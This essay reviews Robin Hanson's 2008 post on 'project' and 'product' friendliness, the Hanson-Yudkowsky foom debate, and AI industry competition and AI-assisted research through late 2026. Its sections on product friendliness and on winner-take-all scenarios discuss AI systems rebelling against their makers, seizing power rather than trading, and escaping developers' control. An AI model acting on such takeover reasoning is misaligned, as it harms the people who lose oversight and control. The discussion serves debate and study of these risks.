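# Robin Hanson's "Friendly Projects vs. Products" (2008) and how the AI industry developed

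## What the 2008 post says and the debate it came from

"Friendly Projects vs. Products" is a blog post of a few hundred words that the economist Robin Hanson published on 5 December 2008. It separates two concerns within the worry that people might build artificial intelligence more capable than themselves and come to regret it. The first is how far ahead the winners would end up, and how they would treat the losers, if several projects raced to build such machines. The second is whether the machines would cooperate with their makers or rebel against them. Hanson was fairly calm about both. He thought that races of this kind usually leave moderate inequality, and that anyone running a project has good reason to keep control of what it builds. If a race did end badly, he expected the main cause to be distrust between projects. If machines did rebel, he expected it to be poor judgement.

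The post was part of a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought the danger much greater. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it as chapter 42 of 62, along with comments the two had left under it. Hanson wrote it for people who had read the previous three weeks of posts, so a newcomer needs some of that background.

### The two debaters and their vocabulary

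Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, after training in physics and philosophy and working for nine years as a computer researcher. He was also an early promoter of prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so that the price works as a forecast. Hanson writes in a short autobiography that he began blogging in November 2006 at Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* entry lists Hanson and Yudkowsky as the blog's main contributors. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Their debate, which included guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, ran from June to December 2008, according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011).

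The debate was about what Yudkowsky called "foom". Human beings can learn but cannot redesign their own brains, whereas a program that understood AI well enough could rewrite its own code, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky expected this loop to run over weeks or hours and to leave one system far smarter than any other. Most critics, according to Yudkowsky, objected to the speed, but Hanson doubted that the gains would accumulate inside a single machine while the rest of the economy stood still. In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, Hanson put the chance of one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Neither figure was a confident forecast of foom. The two also agreed on many points, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a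 century and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly.

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to arrive by a different route, through "ems", or whole-brain emulations. An em is a human mind copied into a computer by scanning a brain and simulating its cells. He guessed, from trends in the relevant technologies, that ems were two to six decades away and would come before hand-written AI. He wrote of "creatures" rather than programs because his general remarks had to cover copies of people as well as software written from scratch.

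"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a benevolent AI, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design such an AI would need. He was concerned with the system's terminal values, the things it pursues for their own sake. Hanson had been using the word more loosely. In "Friendliness Factors", on 16 November, he listed fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor in a product race pulls ahead of the others, and suggested that anyone who feared a runaway winner would have to worry about that winner's "friendliness". His first wording equated being unfriendly with dominating everybody else. Yudkowsky immediately objected that a mind more powerful than all its rivals could be perfectly Friendly, provided it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. The two kinds of friendliness in the December post look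 very much like the two senses in that exchange.

### Total war or winner take all

A sharper dispute began in the week before the post. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that developed working ems a day before anyone else and used that day to speed them up enormously. Shulman had added that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise a private firm in that position. Hanson replied on 29 November with "Total Tech Wars".

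Hanson argued that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe any technology as a war. In the special case of a total war, each side believes that the other wants complete victory and that one side's gain must be the other's loss, so it refuses to share anything. Hanson held that such a war exists exactly when some substantial group believes it does, which makes careless talk about it dangerous. He said most real conflicts take place inside a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. He allowed for an exception if one group made the last breakthrough in brain modelling when computers were already very cheap. That group could become enormously rich overnight, and if it thought it was at war, it might turn its lead into military power.

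Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and preferred "winner take all", by which he meant a property of the technology and not anybody's attitude. In reply he sketched three possible landscapes:

- Progress is smooth, and nobody can take everything even if the participants share nothing.
- Progress is fairly steep. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull away by compound growth, but if everyone shares, the leader stays within reach.
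- Progress has cliffs in it. Even after long and honest sharing, one participant makes a further discovery and can then take over the world.

He said that expectations of war are self-fulfilling only in the second landscape, where he placed molecular nanotechnology. He placed AI in the third. An AI that had no concern for people and was at the top of such a cliff would not trade with them, because it would gain, say, 10 from trade and 1,000 from seizing everything.

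The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky connected this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky called a technology winner-take-all if it tends to give some local party the *option* of becoming a singleton. Whether that party then harms anyone depends on its values. He found a future without a singleton abhorrent, because rival powers would waste vast resources on defence and race each other to use up the universe. He took the second fear from Hanson, whose paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons" had modelled such a race. Bostrom cited the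 same paper among the reasons for wanting a good singleton, but also noted the obvious risk that a singleton gone bad would ruin a whole civilisation.

Hanson did not rule out that people might want a singleton if they could choose which kind, but he worried about the fight that creating one might take. To him, announcing a plan to build an AI that will take over the world sounded like declaring total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket, and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone. Hanson replied that an ant could be forgiven for calling it total war when a human steps on it, though the human may not be trying very hard.

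They were partly arguing about different questions. Hanson was surely right that a takeover plan can provoke a fight whatever the planner's intentions. But whether AI development has sudden jumps is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on how people describe it. Hanson effectively accepted this when he said that anyone who thought AI far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology owed the world a very good argument, and that he was still waiting for it.

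### Bankers instead of generals

Five days later, Hanson returned to the subject with an example from the board game Imperial, in which players are financiers in Europe in the years before the First World War. Each country issues bonds, and whoever has lent a country the most controls its government. Armies and fleets move much as they do in Diplomacy, where each player plays a country and tries to make it win, but players in Imperial try to make money. If a neighbour threatens a country you control, you can fight, or you can buy enough of the neighbour's debt to take control of it and call off the attack. Hanson concluded more generally that groups in conflict can calm the conflict by buying shares in each other.

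Suppose two projects race for a prize worth 100 and the winner takes it all. Winning is then worth 100 more than losing, and either side might do ugly things for that much. If each project's owners first buy 30% of the other, the winning side ends up with 70 and the losing side with 30. The difference shrinks to 40 and each side profits when the other does well, which might give both less reason to do ugly things. In "Friendliness Factors" Hanson had already noted that firms with big shares in each other may care less who wins, and so be more willing to share information.

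The example relies on the rules of Imperial, which guarantee that a bondholder gets paid. A shareholder in a real project depends on courts, and on the winner still having to obey them. In Yudkowsky's third landscape the winner may not have to, so the shares could be worthless just when they matter most.

### Project friendliness

Hanson then defined *project friendliness* as the question of whether a race to build new creatures makes winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. Continuing the previous week's argument, he wrote that people on several sides might treat any race as part of a total war, but that the inequality a race creates is usually "moderate and tolerable".

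Hanson listed remedies for races that threaten to end more unequally. Projects can merge, cooperate more loosely, for instance by sharing information, or buy shares in each other. Even without any agreement, information leaks between projects, and common technical standards make the leaked information easier to use. In "Friendliness Factors", he had already credited these forces with reducing inequality in the past. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality among competitors, and he attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

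The only obstacle Hanson named to these remedies was the ordinary distrust that plagues all human cooperation. Yudkowsky had described that distrust concretely in the em scenario. Partners might publish their methods for speeding up emulated minds, but each would have to trust that no other was holding back a trick that would speed them up tenfold.

The two debated this half of the subject again in person in June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson concluded very little from this, since contrarians usually win such debates.

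### Product friendliness

*Product friendliness* concerns whether the creatures will cooperate with their creators or rebel against them. Hanson argued that the people running a project have "reasonably strong incentives" to avoid a rebellion, because they would be among the first to suffer from it.

Hanson saw one gap in the argument. A project collects much of the profit from creatures that cooperate, but if the creatures are extremely destructive, most of the damage from a rebellion may fall on outsiders. The project's leaders will then take more risk than is good for everybody else, and Hanson allowed that this might give "some grounds for wider regulation". Still, he thought failure would most likely come from builders honestly overestimating their control over their creatures, rather than from bad incentives.

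Hanson closed by saying he had never been sure which of the two problems people mainly meant when they talked about friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied in a comment, "The second one, he said without the tiniest trace of hesitation."

Hanson then added a paragraph to the post. If control of the creatures is the main concern, he wrote, the problem is "the tails of the distribution of bias among project leaders". Even if nineteen of twenty leaders judge the danger correctly, an overconfident twentieth can still release something dangerous. If all of them took the danger seriously, they would isolate their creatures, test the creatures' values and go slowly enough to keep track of progress. So the task is to correct the most mistaken leaders. Yudkowsky hoped to do that by designing a solution and advertising it, but Hanson thought prediction markets might do better, because they pool what many people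 know into a consensus that outsiders can believe.

This paragraph fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the post. Having more projects is reassuring about the first kind of friendliness, because the leader has more rivals close behind, but less reassuring about the second. Hanson had observed in "Friendliness Factors" that the best competitor exceeds the average by more when there are more competitors, and the same should hold for the most reckless one. He had also warned two days earlier that distant topics are the wrong place to settle doubts about prediction markets, since a fair trial needs many similar forecasts over a short time.

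Yudkowsky agreed that the overconfident tail was a problem but did not agree that more caution would solve it. He thought even a careful project would be helpless without mathematics that nobody yet had. That mathematics would have to keep a mind's goals from drifting as it rewrote itself a billion times, and specify exactly the right goals to begin with. He admitted he did not know how to build a Friendly AI. He also denied that testing could replace that knowledge, and Hanson asked him to explain why.

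### Three claims to test

In the title, "products" means the AIs or ems that projects build, not goods on a market. Hanson assumes a race with several entrants and asks what follows. He does not forecast in this post how many companies will make AI or how they will compete. He made that forecast over the next two days in "Shared AI Wins" (6 December) and "Wrapping Up" (7 December), arguing that many developers would advance together by sharing standards and accumulated knowledge.

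Together, the three posts make three claims that can be checked against events. Each needs a separate check, because any one could be false while the others are true. The later posts claim that AI comes from many developers and that no single project gets far ahead of the rest. This claim is the easiest to check, since one can count the developers and measure the gaps between them.

Hanson also claimed that the inequality a race produces is usually moderate and tolerable, but he set no threshold for either word. "Friendliness Factors" offers a measure for "moderate", which is how much better the best competitor is than the second best, the average and the worst. "Tolerable" is harder to measure because it depends on who counts as a loser: a rival company, its workers, or a country with no AI industry of its own.

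The last claim is that developers' own incentives are mostly adequate to keep their creations under control, and that failures will come mainly from overconfidence. An absence of failures would be weak evidence for this, because a system too weak to escape control shows little about whether its developers could have stopped it. Better evidence is how developers behave when caution puts them at a disadvantage, and what they believed about their systems just before one escaped their control.

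## Why Hanson expected many AI developers to advance together

Hanson argued in "Shared AI Wins" and "Wrapping Up" that no AI project would get far ahead of the rest, because developers would share too much. He expected AI to settle on a common design, as most technologies do. Systems would then improve mainly by accumulating knowledge and other small parts, and a part that worked for one developer would soon work for others. The AI industry might grow very fast, but Hanson found it hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

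### Common designs and accumulated content

Hanson wrote that almost every new technology first appears in a great variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. People learn what works by building and using these forms, and the popular design becomes hard to replace because so many others have built around it. Competitors then work on small variations, and those who keep an unusual standard become marginal. AI designs were still very diverse in 2008. Hanson attributed this to their being made by academics and visionaries, who had little reason to make their systems compatible, whereas companies selling software would have plenty.

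Hanson called the most important and least modular features of a system its "architecture", and the many small modular ones its "content". Content includes facts, but also anything else that helps a mind attend to the right patterns. He thought the performance of minds, like that of cells and economies, depends mostly on content. In a 2010 post he mocked the opposite view by imagining a theory of cities so good that its discoverers could build the perfect city, collect trillions in rent and conquer everyone else. Nobody worries about this, because how well a city works depends on getting many details right, and he expected the same of minds.

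Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could improve itself to some extent, and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He suggested testing an AI by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, he argued, but Cyc might only be able to count. Hanson answered that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation.

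Yudkowsky based his case for the importance of architecture largely on a comparison of humans with other apes. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human brain, but four chimpanzees together can't match a person's intelligence, and no number of them can be taught that Paris is the capital of France. He concluded that a change in design had made an enormous difference. Hanson thought the change had mattered mostly because it let people start accumulating culture, a gain that a species can make only once.

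### Could AIs trade what they had learned?

"Shared AI Wins" was a reply to Yudkowsky's "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", posted three days earlier, which argued against the idea of sharing. Someone writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of past games, but nobody sold a ready-made understanding of chess to add to the program. Yudkowsky thought the reason was fundamental. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds on that concept as it learns more, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same code. The barrier would be far higher between AIs of different designs. And as computing gets cheaper, it becomes easier to copy the raw data and do the learning again.

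He expected the same problem with improvements to an AI's code. An AI can change its own program more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written differently, so the gains, and the further gains that build on them, stay with the AI that made the change. He conceded that AIs might trade a very general algorithm. But an AI able to understand and install one could already do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

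Yudkowsky also thought sharing among AIs would do little for humans, whose brains cannot install the upgrades. He compared humanity to a country that no one can invest in. He told Hanson it was much easier to argue that AIs won't zoom ahead of each other than that all of them together won't zoom ahead of people. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to exterminate humans without wrecking those institutions. This dispute is separate from whether AI developers would advance together, since they could keep pace with each other while everyone else fell far behind.

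### How many insights would it take?

By the end of "Wrapping Up", Hanson had reduced the disagreement to how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone can find new architectural insights. If a project found twenty deep insights, each doubling its system's effectiveness and so helping the project just enough to find the next, the system would become 2^20, or about a million, times more effective. Hanson thought this was "nowhere near enough" because he was comparing one small project with the whole world. Ten people made a million times more effective are roughly equal to ten million people, and the world has billions.

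In their 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights might separate existing programs from superhuman ones. But his case for foom relied more on feedback than on any fixed number of doublings. In one of his models, computing power grows as e^t while researchers think at a constant speed. If the researchers run on the computers they design, their total thinking time y obeys dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C, though Yudkowsky did not claim that real growth would do so. Hanson objected that anyone can get such a result by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. He wrote that dozens of factors usually develop together, with several such loops among them, and the total still grows exponentially, with only rare jumps to a faster rate.

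A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on sharing. Two developers start at levels 2 and 1.

| What each developer gains per round | After one round | After two rounds | Leader's ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own level plus half its rival's | 4.5 and 3 | 10.5 and 8.25 | 1.27 |
| Its own level only | 4 and 2 | 8 and 4 | 2 |
| The square of its own level | 6 and 2 | 42 and 6 | 7 |
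| The square of its own level plus half the square of its rival's | 6.5 and 4 | 56.75 and 41.1 | 1.38 |

The leader's advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.27 with sharing and ordinary compound growth, but grows to 7 with no sharing and gains that rise as the square of ability. In the last row, growth is explosive and the gap still narrows. Hanson could therefore be wrong about the speed of self-improvement and right about locality, as long as enough of each gain spreads to other developers.

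### Scoring the debate fifteen years later

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn went through the debate looking for predictions that events had tested. 1a3orn asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by each outcome, and concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall.

1a3orn judged that Hanson had clearly won on the question of sharing. Most AI developers had converged on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. An improvement to transformers helps with speech and images as well as text. Developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers.

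Several commenters disagreed because averaging generally works only if the two networks had the same starting point and shared their early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. One commenter thought this point should go to Yudkowsky, since developers mostly train new systems from scratch and throw the old ones away. The commenters seem right that two finished models cannot easily exchange what they have learned, much as Yudkowsky said. But 1a3orn seems right about developers, who can copy each other's methods and train on much the same text, which is enough to support Hanson's conclusion.

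1a3orn also sided with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human, and that one from 1996 might be enough. But the deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers used graphics chips to train a far larger network than they could have otherwise. The computing power used in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. A commenter replied that researchers in 2008 could have made a lot of progress with today's papers and their own hardware. That may be true, but the researchers who made the progress used huge amounts of hardware, and a project that needs a giant data centre can't be run secretly in a basement.

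Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3, and that small software teams often beat large ones. Ten months later another commenter, Zack M. Davis, counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but still expected small groups to stay within a year of the best.

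Hanson's worst mistake was about Cyc. Davis pointed out in the same thread that Hanson had expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models have learned from vast amounts of ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models come close to that description.

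1a3orn declined to name a winner on the importance of content. Hanson had told Yudkowsky in the comments on "Shared AI Wins" that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models do this, since their makers train them on a large part of everything people have written. Hanson was right that AI would need the content, but he was badly wrong about how AI would acquire it, and Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on that point. Yudkowsky later wrote that even he had been surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needs and how fast such systems improve with more computing power.

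### AlphaGo Zero

The two had already argued about a test case in 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from human experts' games and used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned without any human games. It became superhuman after three days of playing against itself on four of Google's AI chips, and was the strongest version yet.

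Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a better player by discarding all of it. Hanson had expected such accumulated knowledge to hold back sudden gains, and a single laboratory to need components from many other firms. Yudkowsky also pointed out that in just two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human player, without any self-improvement in his sense.

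Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data. AlphaGo Zero added another such tool, and he saw no sign that it was close to the last one needed. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the economy, but Go is a very narrow task.

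Yudkowsky complained that Hanson could say this about any advance, and asked what would change his mind short of the world ending. Hanson answered in a later post that local progress requires AI innovation to be unusually "lumpy", with much of the value arriving in a few big packages. One big advance shows little about lumpiness, just as one big earthquake shows little about how earthquakes are distributed, but two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed checking citations, which are distributed among papers in nearly the same way in most fields. If machine learning were much lumpier than other research, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of citations.

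One reader brought up the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the yield until together they produced 22 kilotons. Citations would not reveal a threshold like that in advance. Still, AlphaGo Zero looks less important now than it did in 2017. Go has fixed rules and a computer can play itself millions of times, whereas the more general systems that came later relied heavily on human writing.

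### What developers share now

Most leading models of 2026 are still transformers or close relatives, so developers now share the kind of common standard Hanson described. Anyone can also download a finished open-weight model and build on it. The best of these models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. That lag is short by the standards of most industries, but it could matter a great deal if Yudkowsky's foom took only weeks.

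Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, works even if the models have no common internal language, because the student model learns from ordinary text. The student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal, but that can be a lot, so a company that sells access to its model is also selling the material for a cheaper imitation. Companies and governments have begun to resist distillation. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that a crackdown on the practice, together with American limits on chips, was threatening the development of Chinese models.

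Developers also publish less about their methods. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In terms of the illustration above, Anthropic was trying to reduce the share of its gains that reached rivals. Hanson had relied on leaks that happen without anyone's consent. These surely continue, but he gave little attention to how hard a leader might work to stop them.

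### AI that does AI research

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what happens when AI improves AI, and until recently there was almost nothing to observe. METR's evaluators examined Anthropic's staffing, computing power, employee surveys and the performance of its released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and the evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

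The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It also falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That might mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals and is keeping some of the gain to itself, which would support Yudkowsky's view, or it might come from differences in how the models were tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more alarmed. METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

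Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own work. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because "recursive self-improvement" in that report covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is much weaker than a program rewriting itself in a small, isolated project.

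If AI does more of the research, a developer's progress will depend more on how good its own models are, and it may not sell the best ones. In 2022, Christiano saw a point in Hanson's favour in the fact that companies were selling their coding tools to everyone instead of keeping them for internal use. If a company kept its strongest model for its own research, rivals couldn't use that model or train their own models on its outputs.

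Forecasters disagree about how soon this will matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Both forecasts are about speed, though, and Hanson had always allowed that AI might advance very quickly. His claim would fail if automated research steadily widened one developer's lead and others with similar designs and amounts of hardware could not catch up.

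## How unequal the race between AI companies has become

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models of similar ability, and a single release could change their order. Meta and the Chinese developers were well behind on the hardest tests, and the differences in money and computing power were larger still. Hanson's phrase "moderate and tolerable" describes the first three companies fairly well but is harder to apply to the rest.

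### The gaps in ability

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson suggested comparing the best competitor with the second best, the average and the worst. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an Intelligence Index that allows a rough version of this comparison. It combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. Most of the weight is on tests with secret questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train their models to pass.

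| Company | Model | Index score, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | 33 |

Anthropic's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Meta's and DeepSeek's come from its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's score is inferred from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above a predecessor that had scored 57. Anthropic's model was therefore about 3 points ahead of the second-best company's. It was 25 points ahead of the median model in its price range and 32 ahead of DeepSeek's, which in October had tied for first among models that anyone could download.

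These gaps depend heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis switched to a harder version of the index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight developer went from 3 points to 12, even though the models hadn't changed. A lead is harder to see on easy tests because the best models all score near the top. A score of 65 also doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 33.

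The order at the top also changes quickly. On 27 October Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By 17 November Google had a model that scored 60, higher than any model on the October list. Even in October, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in only three of the nine evaluations, and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot each came first in at least one of the others.

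Other companies come first on other measures. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the previous generation of models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI led Anthropic 166 to 164 overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design and trading.

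Ordinary users see much smaller differences, so a company can be far behind on research-level physics and still satisfy most people who want help with a letter. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google was first in the week ending 22 November, with a rating of 1527, and Meta was fourth with 1511. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model that is d points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its matches, so Google's model should beat Kimi K3 only about 56% of the time.

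These rankings don't cover the models that companies keep internal, but two mathematical results give some idea of them. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal model had found the main idea on 16 October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, Anthropic first. That problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

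These coincidences are good evidence that neither company was far ahead of the other in mathematics, though perhaps not as good as the close dates make it seem. A company that already has a proof may hurry to publish it once a rival publishes, so two releases can be much closer together than the discoveries were. The coincidences also aren't evidence either way about whether a third company could have done the same.

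### Money, users and computing power

OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). It had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October, a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once a month. Meta signed up 10 million people in the United States and Canada for its Muse agent in six weeks.

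Alberto (2026), in *The State of AI, 2026*, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic earn about 90% of all AI start-up revenue, a figure that excludes Google and Meta. Alberto also warned against reading too much into "run-rate" revenue, which multiplies one month's sales by twelve and so counts a full year of sales to customers who may leave next month. Differences in how sales through partners are counted also make the two companies hard to compare. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted these sales in full, as Anthropic does.

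OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November. So far the biggest financial winner is a supplier, a possibility that Hanson's two kinds of friendliness don't cover.

Computing power is much less equal than test scores. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI sites had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure compares only two sites, but Epoch's explanation applies to all of China. The country has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work.

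### Why there are several leaders but few entrants

Any company that wants to compete at the top has to pay for a huge training run before it can sell any answers. This keeps most companies out, and it might also let one company eventually push out the others. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued that AI has the features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than two. AI seems to fit this definition, because training costs a lot and each further answer costs little. They also expected popular models to collect more data from users, improve faster and so become more popular still. They wanted governments to consider acting early, for instance by regulating AI companies somewhat like utilities.

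In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accepted that only "three, maybe three and a half" companies work at the frontier but rejected the forecast. They compared training costs with the size of the market. GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train and perhaps $5 billion to answer users' questions, against revenue of more than $10 billion. If two companies each trained such a model and split the customers, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, which the revenue would still cover.

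One company would still be cheaper than two in this example, so the formal definition of a natural monopoly applies. Goldstein and Salib show only that the duplication is affordable, and OpenAI's losses make even this less certain. Goldstein and Salib attributed such losses mainly to investment in research and growth, but if a company must repeat that investment for every new model, it is an ordinary cost of competing.

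Their better argument concerns companies shortly behind the leaders. They cited an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion training run would cost $125 million two years later. More computing power also brings diminishing returns. If a model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, roughly what early research on language models found, a developer with a tenth of the computing power has an error only about 12% higher. This helps explain how Chinese developers stay in the race with so much less hardware.

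Goldstein and Salib expected the followers to stay about six months behind. The October index is evidence against this. On its harder tests, the best models with released weights scored 26 points below the leader, and they scored lower than even Anthropic's small, cheap model. A small difference in average error can apparently lead to a large difference in how many hard problems a model solves.

They seem to be right about user data for now. Developers improve their best models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, which requires well-designed problems more than a billion conversations with users. But feedback could return without users if models help build their successors.

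In 2019, Hanson discussed the size of AI companies in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He recalled that Marx and Engels had expected a monopolist to take over every industry, but that most economists now disagree. It makes sense for a company to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller companies tend to be more efficient. Hanson was sympathetic to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had pictured advanced AI as many narrow services, often from separate companies. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected that systems trained as a whole usually beat systems assembled from parts, so a single general agent would outperform Drexler's services at most tasks.

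Shah was closer to what happened. A handful of general models now write software, answer legal questions and do physics, so a buyer does not need a separate supplier for each. But Hanson was right that this need not produce a single giant company. He also advised people who feared giant companies to remove whatever else makes technology companies large, including the fixed cost of complying with regulation. That advice matters for AI because a safety rule that costs every developer the same amount burdens the smallest much more.

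### Buying shares in rivals

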